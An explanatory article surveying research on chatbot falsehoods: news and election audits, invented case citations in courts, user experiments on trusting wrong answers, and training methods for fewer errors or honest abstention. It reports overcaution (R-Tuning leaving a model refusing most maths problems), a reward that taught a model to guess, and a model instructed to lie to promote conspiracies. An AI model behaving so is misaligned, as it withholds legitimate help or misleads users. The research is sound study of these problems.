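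The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2025. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries tested the same four chatbots in 14 languages. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that chatbots routinely misrepresent the news in every language and country tested. The best-known result is that 45% of answers had a significant issue of any kind, including poor sourcing. The title of Bersin (2025), *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers*, is misleading because it describes all of these answers as erroneous.

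The fall from 51% to 45% is weak evidence of improvement. The second study added many languages, countries and markers, any of which could have moved the figure by six points. In the first study, the BBC also gave the chatbots access to its website. Both studies are old for this field and cannot show how the products of late 2026 handle the news.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Three of these audits had similar results. Demos found errors in 34.1% of answers and Forum AI in nearly 36%. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a third audit, by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found false information in one in three answers from the ten most popular chatbots. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the three tests used different products, questions and dates, and NewsGuard's included a question built on a fabricated claim.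 These differences mean that the similar results don't confirm each other and that an average of the audits would be misleading.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, elections, 2026 | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Saturn, money, 2026 | Anything required missing or wrong | 57% |
| BBC, news, 2024 | A significant issue of any kind | 51% |
| EBU and BBC, news, 2025 | A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
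| Forum AI, elections, 2026 | A factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Demos, elections, 2026 | A factual error | 34.1% |
| BBC, news, 2024 (answers citing the BBC) | A factual error | 19% |

The four highest rates come from the broad definitions of failure, and the three lowest come from the narrow ones. Forum AI's audit and the BBC's 2024 study each appear twice, and each has a rate under the narrower definition that is less than half its rate under the broader one.

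The choice of questions matters about as much. Saturn's models passed 54% of the time on the easiest questions and 12% on the hard ones. A test with nine easy questions for every hard one would have given them a pass rate of about 50%, and the reverse mixture would have given them 16%. To learn how often users get a bad answer, an auditor would need to know what users ask:

failure rate in use = sum of (share of users' questions of each kind × failure rate on that kind)

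Only the companies see what everybody asks, so auditors can rarely fill in the first part of this formula and choose questions for other reasons, such as the harm a wrong answer would do. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, explained its choices in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an audit of six companies' default models before the American midterm elections. For each of ten states, it wrote 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five adversarial ones about disputed claims or past controversies. It also compared answers in English and Spanish. Adversarial questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but they would probably make up much less than a quarter of what voters ask, so separate results for the two kinds of question are more informative than any average of them.

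Audit results also depend on how the auditor counts abstentions. When the Reuters Institute put 100 questions about the 2024 British election to three chatbots, ChatGPT usually answered and Gemini often declined. Declining improves Gemini's rating if the auditor counts only false statements, but lowers it if the auditor counts every question without a correct answer, as benchmarks do when they give no credit for abstaining.

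Audit results also depend on which version of a product is tested. Free models failed 14 percentage points more often than paid ones in Saturn's test, so an average depends on how many of each the auditor includes. Saturn gave every model the same weight, although some have far more users than others. An auditor who uses a company's programming interface may also get a model without the instructions or web search that the public version has. Web access can supply a tax rate that changed last month, but it does not eliminate errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although they fetch documents before answering.

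Finally, each of these rates reflects when the test was done, because both the chatbots and the facts change within months. For example, an answer that was correct when Which? wrote its questions could be wrong after the next budget.

A fair comparison would use the same questions, marking scheme and kind of account on the same days. Full Fact's daily questions come closest to that. Differences between products or between easy and hard questions within a single audit can also be informative if the auditor asked enough questions.

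### Invented cases in court

Court judgments record chatbot errors that reached a judge, rather than errors that testers went looking for in an audit. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a chatbot can make up a decision with a plausible name, date and reference.

In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court in London. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report, adds that two senior judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, so she may have received it without opening a chatbot.

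Most of the people involved in such incidents in Britain are non-lawyers who represent themselves, often in employment tribunals, and may have no easy way to look up a judgment. But lawyers keep making the same mistake. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a Californian lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

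Damien Charlotin, whom Robert (2026) profiles in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, keeps a public database of these cases from around the world. As of 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that downloaded the list two days later. The database normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He also notes that the list does not cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

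The count cannot serve as an error rate because nobody knows how many legal documents people have written with a chatbot's help. Without that number, 2,184 cases could represent one document in a hundred or one in a million. Several things have to happen before a made-up citation enters the database:

recorded cases = documents written with AI × share with an invented citation × share of those filed unchecked × share of those that a court notices and records

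A change in any of these four factors changes the count. The figures below are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Share of those filed unchecked | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those noticed and recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 400 | 1,200 |

In this example, the chatbots have become twice as reliable, yet the number of recorded cases has tripled because more people use them and judges have become better at spotting the fakes. Real courts may well have become better at this too, since several years of publicity have given judges and opposing lawyers good reason to look up an unfamiliar case. The count could also fall without any improvement in chatbots if judges grew tired of the problem and stopped mentioning it in their decisions.

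The total is also a poor guide to the trend because it can hardly ever fall. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found strong growth in the monthly number of incidents from May 2023 to December 2025, with especially rapid growth in 2025. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that the database held 712 cases by that December and was gaining five or six a day. Over the next ten months or so, it gained 1,472 more, or about five a day. The total therefore tripled while the daily rate stayed roughly the same. If more people were using AI for legal work by then, the steady rate could mean that errors per document fell, but it could equally reflect a limit on how many cases one researcher can record.

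Counts for a single country can differ just as widely. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October 2026 by including both suspected and confirmed cases. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 in England and Wales (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The Bureau looked only at judgments published in 2026, but it included undisclosed uses of AI that involved no invented case. In one, a police officer had asked Copilot to turn a transcript of a mother's interviews into a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

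Court records also provide little information about which chatbots are at fault. In most of the incidents that Social Science Space examined, nobody had identified the model. Months can pass between a filing and the judgment that mentions it, and many people use free or older models. The continuing flow of court cases is therefore consistent with Queen and Zou's finding that some of the newest models rarely make up citations.

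## Experiments on whether people notice the errors

The lawyers who filed made-up cases apparently saw nothing wrong with them. How much harm a chatbot's false answers do depends partly on whether readers notice:

false answers believed = false answers given × share that readers do not notice

Benchmarks and audits measure the first factor, and experiments on readers measure the second.

Anyone who knows the language can spot a broken sentence, but to spot a false date, a reader has to know the right one and have some reason to think of it, which a well-written reply doesn't provide. *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025), a framework for studying hallucinations, suggests that an authoritative style may invite trust or shallow processing, in which people don't question what they read. Mayerhofer and colleagues found some support for this in 2025, when several participants rated a chatbot as more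 reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense", which can easily be true of false answers too.

### Chatty, warm and polite chatbots

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false health advice. They told 477 American adults that they were helping to test a new health assistant called Aida. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, one of Aida's false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

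According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report, everyone saw the same prepared dialogue. In the conversational version, Aida also greeted people, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. People trusted this version more, including its false claims.

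But they did not think it was more accurate or objective. The style weakened their belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make judgements or detect emotions, which Liao and Sundar call the negative machine heuristic. People who held this belief less strongly trusted Aida more. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random but could only measure the belief.

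*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, and the chatbot suggested the right answer to three and a wrong answer to the others. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version.

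Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly the same, with odds 1.9 times as high, and narrowly missed significance. Warmth therefore probably makes people agree somewhat more whether the chatbot is right or wrong. It had no clear effect on how many questions participants got right. The versions also differed only modestly, since participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one.

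In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. A friendly manner therefore does not always make people easier to mislead, but there are too few experiments to know which of politeness, warmth and small talk matter.

### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell readers that chatbots make things up. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested this on 419 people, who rated the accuracy of genuine texts and of texts with minor or major hallucinations. Some first saw a warning about hallucinations. The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of false text but did not significantly change the ratings of genuine text, which suggests that it did not simply make people suspicious of everything.

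The warning had less effect on what people did with the texts. Those who saw it clicked "dislike" more often, but they were about as likely as the others to like or share a text. A warning may therefore make readers more doubtful without doing much to slow the spread of falsehoods.

Liao and Sundar had less success with a cue that gave people no way to check anything. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век calls it a button that did not work. Trust in Aida was almost the same with the cue as without it. An icon is easy to overlook, and people may also overlook a caution that a chatbot prints under every reply.

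Practice with an AI helper does not seem to teach people to spot falsehoods either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real and discussing them with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% when they had the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week, their unassisted accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3%.

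### Verification tools

Liao and Sundar also tried a button that let people check Aida's claims. One group had to click it to continue, and another could choose whether to click. People who checked found the information much less credible and trusted Aida less. The group that had to click is better evidence, because people who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Of the 122 people who could choose, 61 clicked. The benefit of an optional tool depends heavily on this share:

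share misled = share who check × share misled after checking + share who do not check × share misled without checking

Suppose a false claim misleads 60% of readers who do not check it and 20% of those who do. If half of all readers check, it misleads 40% of them. If only a fifth check, it misleads 52%, so the tool helps little.

A survey may better reflect what people do at home. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) asked 297 people how they look for health information. Of the 63 who used chatbots, 12 (about a fifth) cross-checked what they read and 30 followed the advice. People were less likely to cross-check information from chatbots than from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and also less likely to act on it. The sample is small, and people may misremember how often they check.

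All of Aida's claims in the experiment were false, so Liao and Sundar could not test how checking affects trust in a true answer. A good tool should raise that trust or leave it unchanged. If having to check makes people doubt everything, the tool would also lead them to reject good advice.

### Web search beside the chatbot

Because most people who use a chatbot can also open a search engine, Yazan and colleagues put a button beside their chatbot that opened Google's results for the question. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

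The chatbot's answer still strongly influenced participants' choices. For a question of average difficulty, the paper's statistical model implies that a typical participant with the neutral chatbot chose the right answer about 70% of the time when the chatbot was right and about 23% of the time when it was wrong. Picking one of the four options at random would be right 25% of the time.

Participants were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, which is probably the study's most direct evidence that they did not notice the errors. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person, with 82 of the 199 participants visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, although the researchers measured trust only after the test, which could have changed it.

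Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate. One reason is that Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict. One asks which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela, and anyone who checked Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries would have seen Venezuela ranked above Colombia, the right answer. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use existing questions that chatbots had answered incorrectly, but newer models got most of them right. Searching would probably help more with ordinary questions.

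People who generally consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot, were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a strategy. But the same people did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so their advantage may come from other traits of theirs rather than from the second opinion.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to accept its answer. People who knew more about how chatbots work did better on these questions, though they did not check more often. Doubting the chatbot helped when it was wrong, but people who thought a question was too hard for it also rejected its correct answers.

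Every participant had web search, so the study shows that misplaced trust persists when people can search, but not how much search reduces it. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people who looked things up while answering medical questions agreed less blindly with an AI system and were more accurate. Overall, however, people with the AI system did worse than people without one.

### Scripts and low stakes

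Aida's users picked one prompt from a list, and each false claim stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. Yazan and colleagues paid 10 pence for each right answer. A patient deciding about chemotherapy has more time and a much stronger reason to check, so a chatbot may mislead that patient less easily than these experiments suggest.

These experiments could also understate how often people miss errors. In the test by Yazan and colleagues, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and one participant remarked that chatbots "were mostly wrong". People have less reason to watch for errors when a chatbot is nearly always right.

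Unscripted conversations can also mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative than the others did and came away with more trust in AI.

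A later correction reversed the effect, so the false beliefs were not permanent. Telling the model to state only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. The experiment shows that false text from a chatbot can change people's minds in a real conversation. It does not show how often ordinary hallucinations do so, because those are accidental, whereas the falsehoods in the experiment were selected to persuade.

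### Has better grammar removed a useful cue?

Some readers treat careless writing as a sign that the writer was also careless with facts. If chatbots no longer make grammatical errors, those readers lose this cue even though the false answers remain. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues more broadly that the strategies people use to judge familiar sources leave them with a new problem when they read a chatbot's output.

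The cue can work only if false texts contain more language mistakes than true ones. Take 100 texts, half of them false, with these invented figures:

| | False | True | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts with obvious language mistakes | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Texts without them | 20 | 40 | 33% |

A reader who sees a text without grammatical mistakes can reasonably put the chance that it is false at one in three. If a chatbot then writes all 100 texts without grammatical mistakes and half are still false, the chance is one in two, but a reader used to the earlier odds will still assume one in three.

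This reasoning is sound, but no experiment here tests it directly, because Aida's small talk and the warm chatbot's emojis have nothing to do with grammar. A proper test would show people the same true and false claims with and without grammatical mistakes, and measure whether the mistakes help them tell the true claims from the false ones or only make them distrust both.

The cue was also probably never very useful with chatbots. The 2015 subtitle model could already write natural sentences that were false and awkward ones that were true. Readers more likely learned to rely on the cue from human writing, where someone who is careful about spelling may also be careful about facts.

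Readers may believe fewer falsehoods than before, even if they have lost a useful cue. If an old chatbot gave false answers 40% of the time and readers noticed half of them, they would believe a false answer 20% of the time. If a new chatbot gave false answers 5% of the time, they would believe one at most 5% of the time, even if they noticed none of them.

In languages with little training text, language mistakes can still alert readers to an unreliable answer, but they can also mislead. A chatbot that writes "gaothmhoill" for "windmill" in Irish has made an obvious mistake, but everything else it says about windmills may be true.

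## Trials of training methods that reduce errors

Readers overlook many of a chatbot's errors, so it helps to train models that make fewer. For languages with little training text, the main way to reduce grammatical errors is to add more. Extra text reduces false answers less because no collection covers every fact, so most methods instead train a model to decline to answer or to state how likely its answer is to be correct.

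### More text in the language

Common Crawl contains about a thousand times as much English text as Basque. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues tested which kinds of extra training would improve a chatbot's Basque. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which could write Basque but often made serious mistakes. They trained 17 versions of it on different mixtures of Basque text (4.3 million documents, or about 3.5 billion tokens), English instructions with replies, and Basque translations of those instructions.

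Over two weeks, about 1,680 Basque speakers entered their own prompts and compared pairs of replies, judging the content and the language separately. The researchers converted the 12,890 judgments into ratings. The larger the gap between two models' ratings, the more often people preferred the higher-rated model.

| Model | Language rating | Content rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama chatbot, 8B | 783 | 766 |
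| 8B with Basque text and English instructions | 1,036 | 1,031 |
| 8B with Basque text and Basque instructions | 1,034 | 1,045 |
| 70B with Basque text and English instructions | 1,083 | 1,127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,082 | 1,150 |
| GPT-4o | 1,093 | 1,183 |

If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the gap between the first two rows means that people would prefer the retrained model's Basque about 81% of the time. The language of the instructions made almost no difference to the language rating, so the plain Basque text probably caused most of the improvement. M-GATE showed only a correlation between a language's share of the web and how well models translate it. In the Basque trial, the researchers changed the amount of text themselves, which is much better evidence that a lack of text causes the errors.

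Training on extra text brought the 70-billion-parameter version's Basque to about the level of two leading commercial models of 2024, but GPT-4o still scored clearly higher on content.

The retrained chatbots did worse in English and Spanish. The 8-billion-parameter version with English instructions also gave unsafe replies to 24% of harmful requests in Basque, up from 8%, and to 16% in English, up from 4%. Sainz and colleagues attribute the low original rate in Basque to the model's poor understanding of the requests, but that cannot explain the rise in English. Each test probably used only about 25 requests, since all the rates are multiples of 4%. The larger model became safer after retraining. The ratings show that people preferred the new model's Basque, but they don't measure how many mistakes it still makes.

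Such a project can require little computing. In *Soro*, Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) describe chatbots for Tajik, built by training Google's Gemma 3 models on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik text. This stage used about one eight-thousandth as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and took less than two days per model on eight processors. Finding the text was harder. The team scanned or transcribed school textbooks and had Gemini translate educational web pages from English.

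The finished models did substantially better than the original Gemma models on tests in Tajik. Liashkov and colleagues averaged the retrained models' parameters with those of the originals to protect the models' other abilities. Gemini also wrote the 40,000 example replies for fine-tuning. Native speakers checked several hundred of these and found few defects, but the new models could learn any recurring mistakes in Gemini's Tajik that the checkers missed.

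### Tokenizers that fit the language

The German word "Rathaus" (town hall) consists of "Rat" and "Haus". A tokenizer built mostly on English text may join the "t" and the "h" first, because "th" is common in English, and then cannot split the word after "Rat". Meister, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *LangMAP* without changing the model's vocabulary. Their method estimates how common each token is in each language and splits a word in the most probable way.

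The new splits matched the real parts of words better than the old ones in all four Latin-script languages that Meister and colleagues tested. But when they fine-tuned two small models with the old and new splits and tested them on minimal pairs, only one of the nine differences in grammatical accuracy was statistically significant. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) likewise found no consistent relationship in Arabic between how well a tokenizer follows the structure of words and how well a model forms them.

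Models therefore seem able to learn correct word forms even when the tokenizer splits words awkwardly. But the LangMAP trial changed the splits only after pretraining, and it did not cover languages with very little pretraining text, where a better tokenizer might help more. A suitable tokenizer also saves money by using fewer tokens. Gemma 3 uses 2.4 tokens per Tajik word and Qwen 3 uses 2.9, so Gemma 3 can fit more Tajik into the same number of tokens.

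### Post-training without translated replies

A model with good grammar after pretraining can lose some of it when developers turn it into a chatbot. Few small languages have a large collection of replies written by native speakers, so developers often train the model on machine translations of English replies, and it learns their unnatural phrasing.

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) compared training a model to imitate translated replies with a method that never trains it on them. Both methods started from the same Norwegian base model and used the same translated questions. In the second method, the model learned the chat format from 1,000 English conversations and then wrote eight replies to each Norwegian question. Another model, Mistral Nemo, graded these replies, and the training made those with high grades more likely.

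Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two versions' replies to 100 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, the version that trained on its own replies scored 67.5%. It won roughly half of the comparisons outright, tied about a third and lost about a sixth. It also scored 91.8% against Mistral Nemo, which had graded its replies in training. Mistral Nemo writes clumsy Norwegian, but this did no harm because it supplied only grades, not sentences for the model to imitate.

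The trial did not include replies written by native speakers, so it cannot show whether such replies would work even better. Both Norwegian versions were also very fluent, differing mainly in occasional traces of translation. Fluency is also partly a matter of taste. When a rater preferred one reply, the choice matched the group's verdict 83% of the time. In *LuxIT* (2025), a trial of Luxembourgish, human raters agreed poorly.

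Grammar can also serve as the reward. *SAGA* (2026) uses a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, to decide which of a model's outputs is more grammatical, and then trains the model to prefer it. This improved the grammar of four model families in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian without any human ratings. A different parser and native speakers confirmed the improvement, which makes it less likely that the models had only learned to suit the first parser's quirks.

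Training can improve a model's grammar without making its answers more accurate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned four models on about 118,000 examples, nearly all in Greek. All four models' grammar improved, but their accuracy on reasoning questions hardly changed. The researchers also trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. Its accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. If other training methods vary as much from run to run, a difference of a few points in a trial that trained each model only once could easily be due to chance.

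### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to show it examples of abstention, as a method called R-Tuning does. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with a version of R-Tuning. For that version, they had the model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the edited data.

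One weakness of the procedure is that a question keeps its correct answer even if the model answers it correctly only once in 256 attempts, so the fine-tuning still teaches the model to answer questions it nearly always gets wrong.

R-Tuning can also make a model far too cautious. After R-Tuning on factual questions, none of which concerned mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 91.3% of the problems in a test of school mathematics. Its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, but its right answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, a loss of about eight right answers for every wrong one avoided.

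Preference training can also target false answers, but an ordinary version increased them. Without documents to consult, Llama initially answered 53.1% of the questions in four factual tests wrongly and 32.1% correctly. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, it answered 57.8% wrongly and 20.7% correctly. A variant called RLKF, which encourages a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge, reduced wrong answers from the initial 53.1% to 34.7%, but also reduced right answers from 32.1% to 24.9%.

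### A reward with three outcomes

Wei and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, changed the reward instead. Their method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a reward that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

In both cases, the model writes a group of replies to each question, and the training compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Replies above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose three of four replies are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". Under the two-way reward, all four score −1, so none is above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0 and the average is −0.75, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions.

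If the other three replies are right, the average is 0.75 and the abstention scores 0.75 below it, so the model becomes less likely to abstain. The three-way reward therefore encourages abstention whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones. A one-point penalty for wrong answers in an exam sets the same 50% threshold.

The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B when it was given retrieved documents and tested on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The abstention figures are the total minus the right and wrong answers.

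| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The last two versions differ only in how the training rewarded "I don't know", so this trial provides the evidence that the experiments on causes lacked. When an abstention scored no better than an error, the model stopped abstaining. Without documents, the two-way reward raised the average share of wrong answers over the four tests from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the three-way reward lowered it to 20.5%. The two-way reward thus taught the model to guess, as Kalai and colleagues had argued such grading does. The gap between the two rewards' results is much too large to be the chance variation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos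 found. The trial does not show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots has the same cause, since their developers may use other rewards.

Because the model was more cautious with the three-way reward, it gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers on CRAG than with the two-way reward, but also 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. It therefore avoided more than five errors for each right answer it lost. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, a. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2, so a larger a means the model must be more confident before answering is the better choice.

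| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining to answer from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by only another 3.6 percentage points and right answers by another 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their measure subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as the training reward does. If the measure subtracted three points, as it might for medical questions, the most cautious version would score highest.

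All the training questions came from CRAG, and the effects of training carried over unevenly to other subjects. On school mathematics, the model abstained on 2.7% of the problems, and its right answers rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. The result was worse for Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that require combining several facts. When it answered without documents, its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

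Both models in the main trial are small. Another language model graded the answers, although two other judges gave similar results. A large commercial model can also learn to abstain often, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show.

### Rewarding honest confidence

An abstention withholds an answer that may be right. A model could instead give its best answer and state how likely it is to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1, and receives

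reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards being right. The second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950 under the name Brier score.

Suppose a model's best guess at a chemist's birth year has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, its reward is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 when the guess is right and −0.9² = −0.81 when it is wrong. Its average reward is 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27. The table shows its average reward for stating other confidence levels.

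| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If the reward measured only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The first term prevents this. When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward equals the square of its chance of being right, so an answer with a 50% chance gets 0.25 on average and one that is certain to be wrong gets 0. The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

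Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, which covered subjects including trivia, science and mathematics.

| | Base model | Reward for correctness only | RLCR |
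|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, similar questions | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy, six other sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |

On similar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On new subjects, the error was 21 points, which was less than half the error with the ordinary reward but still too large for users to take a figure like "80% sure" literally.

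RLCR also did not reduce the model's error rate on the kind of question it trained on. About 38% of its answers to those questions were still false, and the benefit depends on a user or a program acting on the stated confidence. The average reply grew from 92 to 249 tokens because the model wrote out its reasons for doubt. Leaving those reasons out cut the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error to 9 points, still far below 37.

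In a separate trial on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

Later trials found larger drops in accuracy on harder problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLCR reduced overconfidence on a 2024 mathematics competition but lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. On programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%. These results are consistent with the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which concerns the behaviour that earns the highest reward. Training may not reach that behaviour when one signal is used to teach two skills at once. The later paper's method separates the two goals during training, and it scored 41.6% on the competition with about the same reduction in overconfidence.

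The method also depends on which confidence values the model already tends to write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the values that appear in its own replies during training. A model that always writes "95%" never receives the better reward for writing "30%", so it can't learn from that reward.

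### Making caution adjustable

TruthRL sets the same level of caution for every question and every user, but several successors from 2026 let it vary. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, first estimates how often the model answers each training question correctly, then rewards abstaining more on questions it usually gets wrong. In the simplest case, the reward for abstaining is one minus the chance of a right answer, so it is 0.8 for a question the model gets right 20% of the time and 0.1 for one it gets right 90% of the time. If the model starts to abstain too often, the method lowers this reward. *CalibraRL* (2026) makes a similar adjustment during training, using the model's other replies to the same question, and reports more precise answers on three sets of questions.

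These corrections matter because excessive refusal can be hard to undo. If all the replies in a group are "I don't know", they all get the same reward, so comparing them doesn't train the model to try answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies collapse in this kind of training and proposes a repair.

Users also need different levels of caution from a model. If training uses a fixed penalty for wrong answers, a developer who wants a more careful model for legal questions usually has to train another one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a single model with an adjustable confidence target and reports that the training largely preserves the model's general abilities. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to include the penalty for a wrong answer in each question.

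### Will developers want a more cautious model?

A common objection is that a developer who trains a model to abstain will lose to one who doesn't. The TruthRL results show how this could happen. With documents, and averaged over the four tests, the Llama version trained with the two-way reward answered 52.2% of the questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly. The version trained with the three-way reward answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% incorrectly. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put the two-way version well ahead, despite its higher error rate.

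Kalai and colleagues reply that the scoring can change. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, the cautious version scores 25.6 and the other 4.5. But so far the main ranking by Artificial Analysis gives little weight to avoiding false answers, so developers are still under little pressure to reduce them.

Even with new scoring rules, if users prefer confident answers, preference training would still teach the model to give them. Users may accept a chatbot that states its confidence more readily than one that declines to answer, because they still get an answer. However, the trials of RLCR tested only whether the stated confidence was accurate, not whether people would prefer such a chatbot or pay attention to its confidence ratings.

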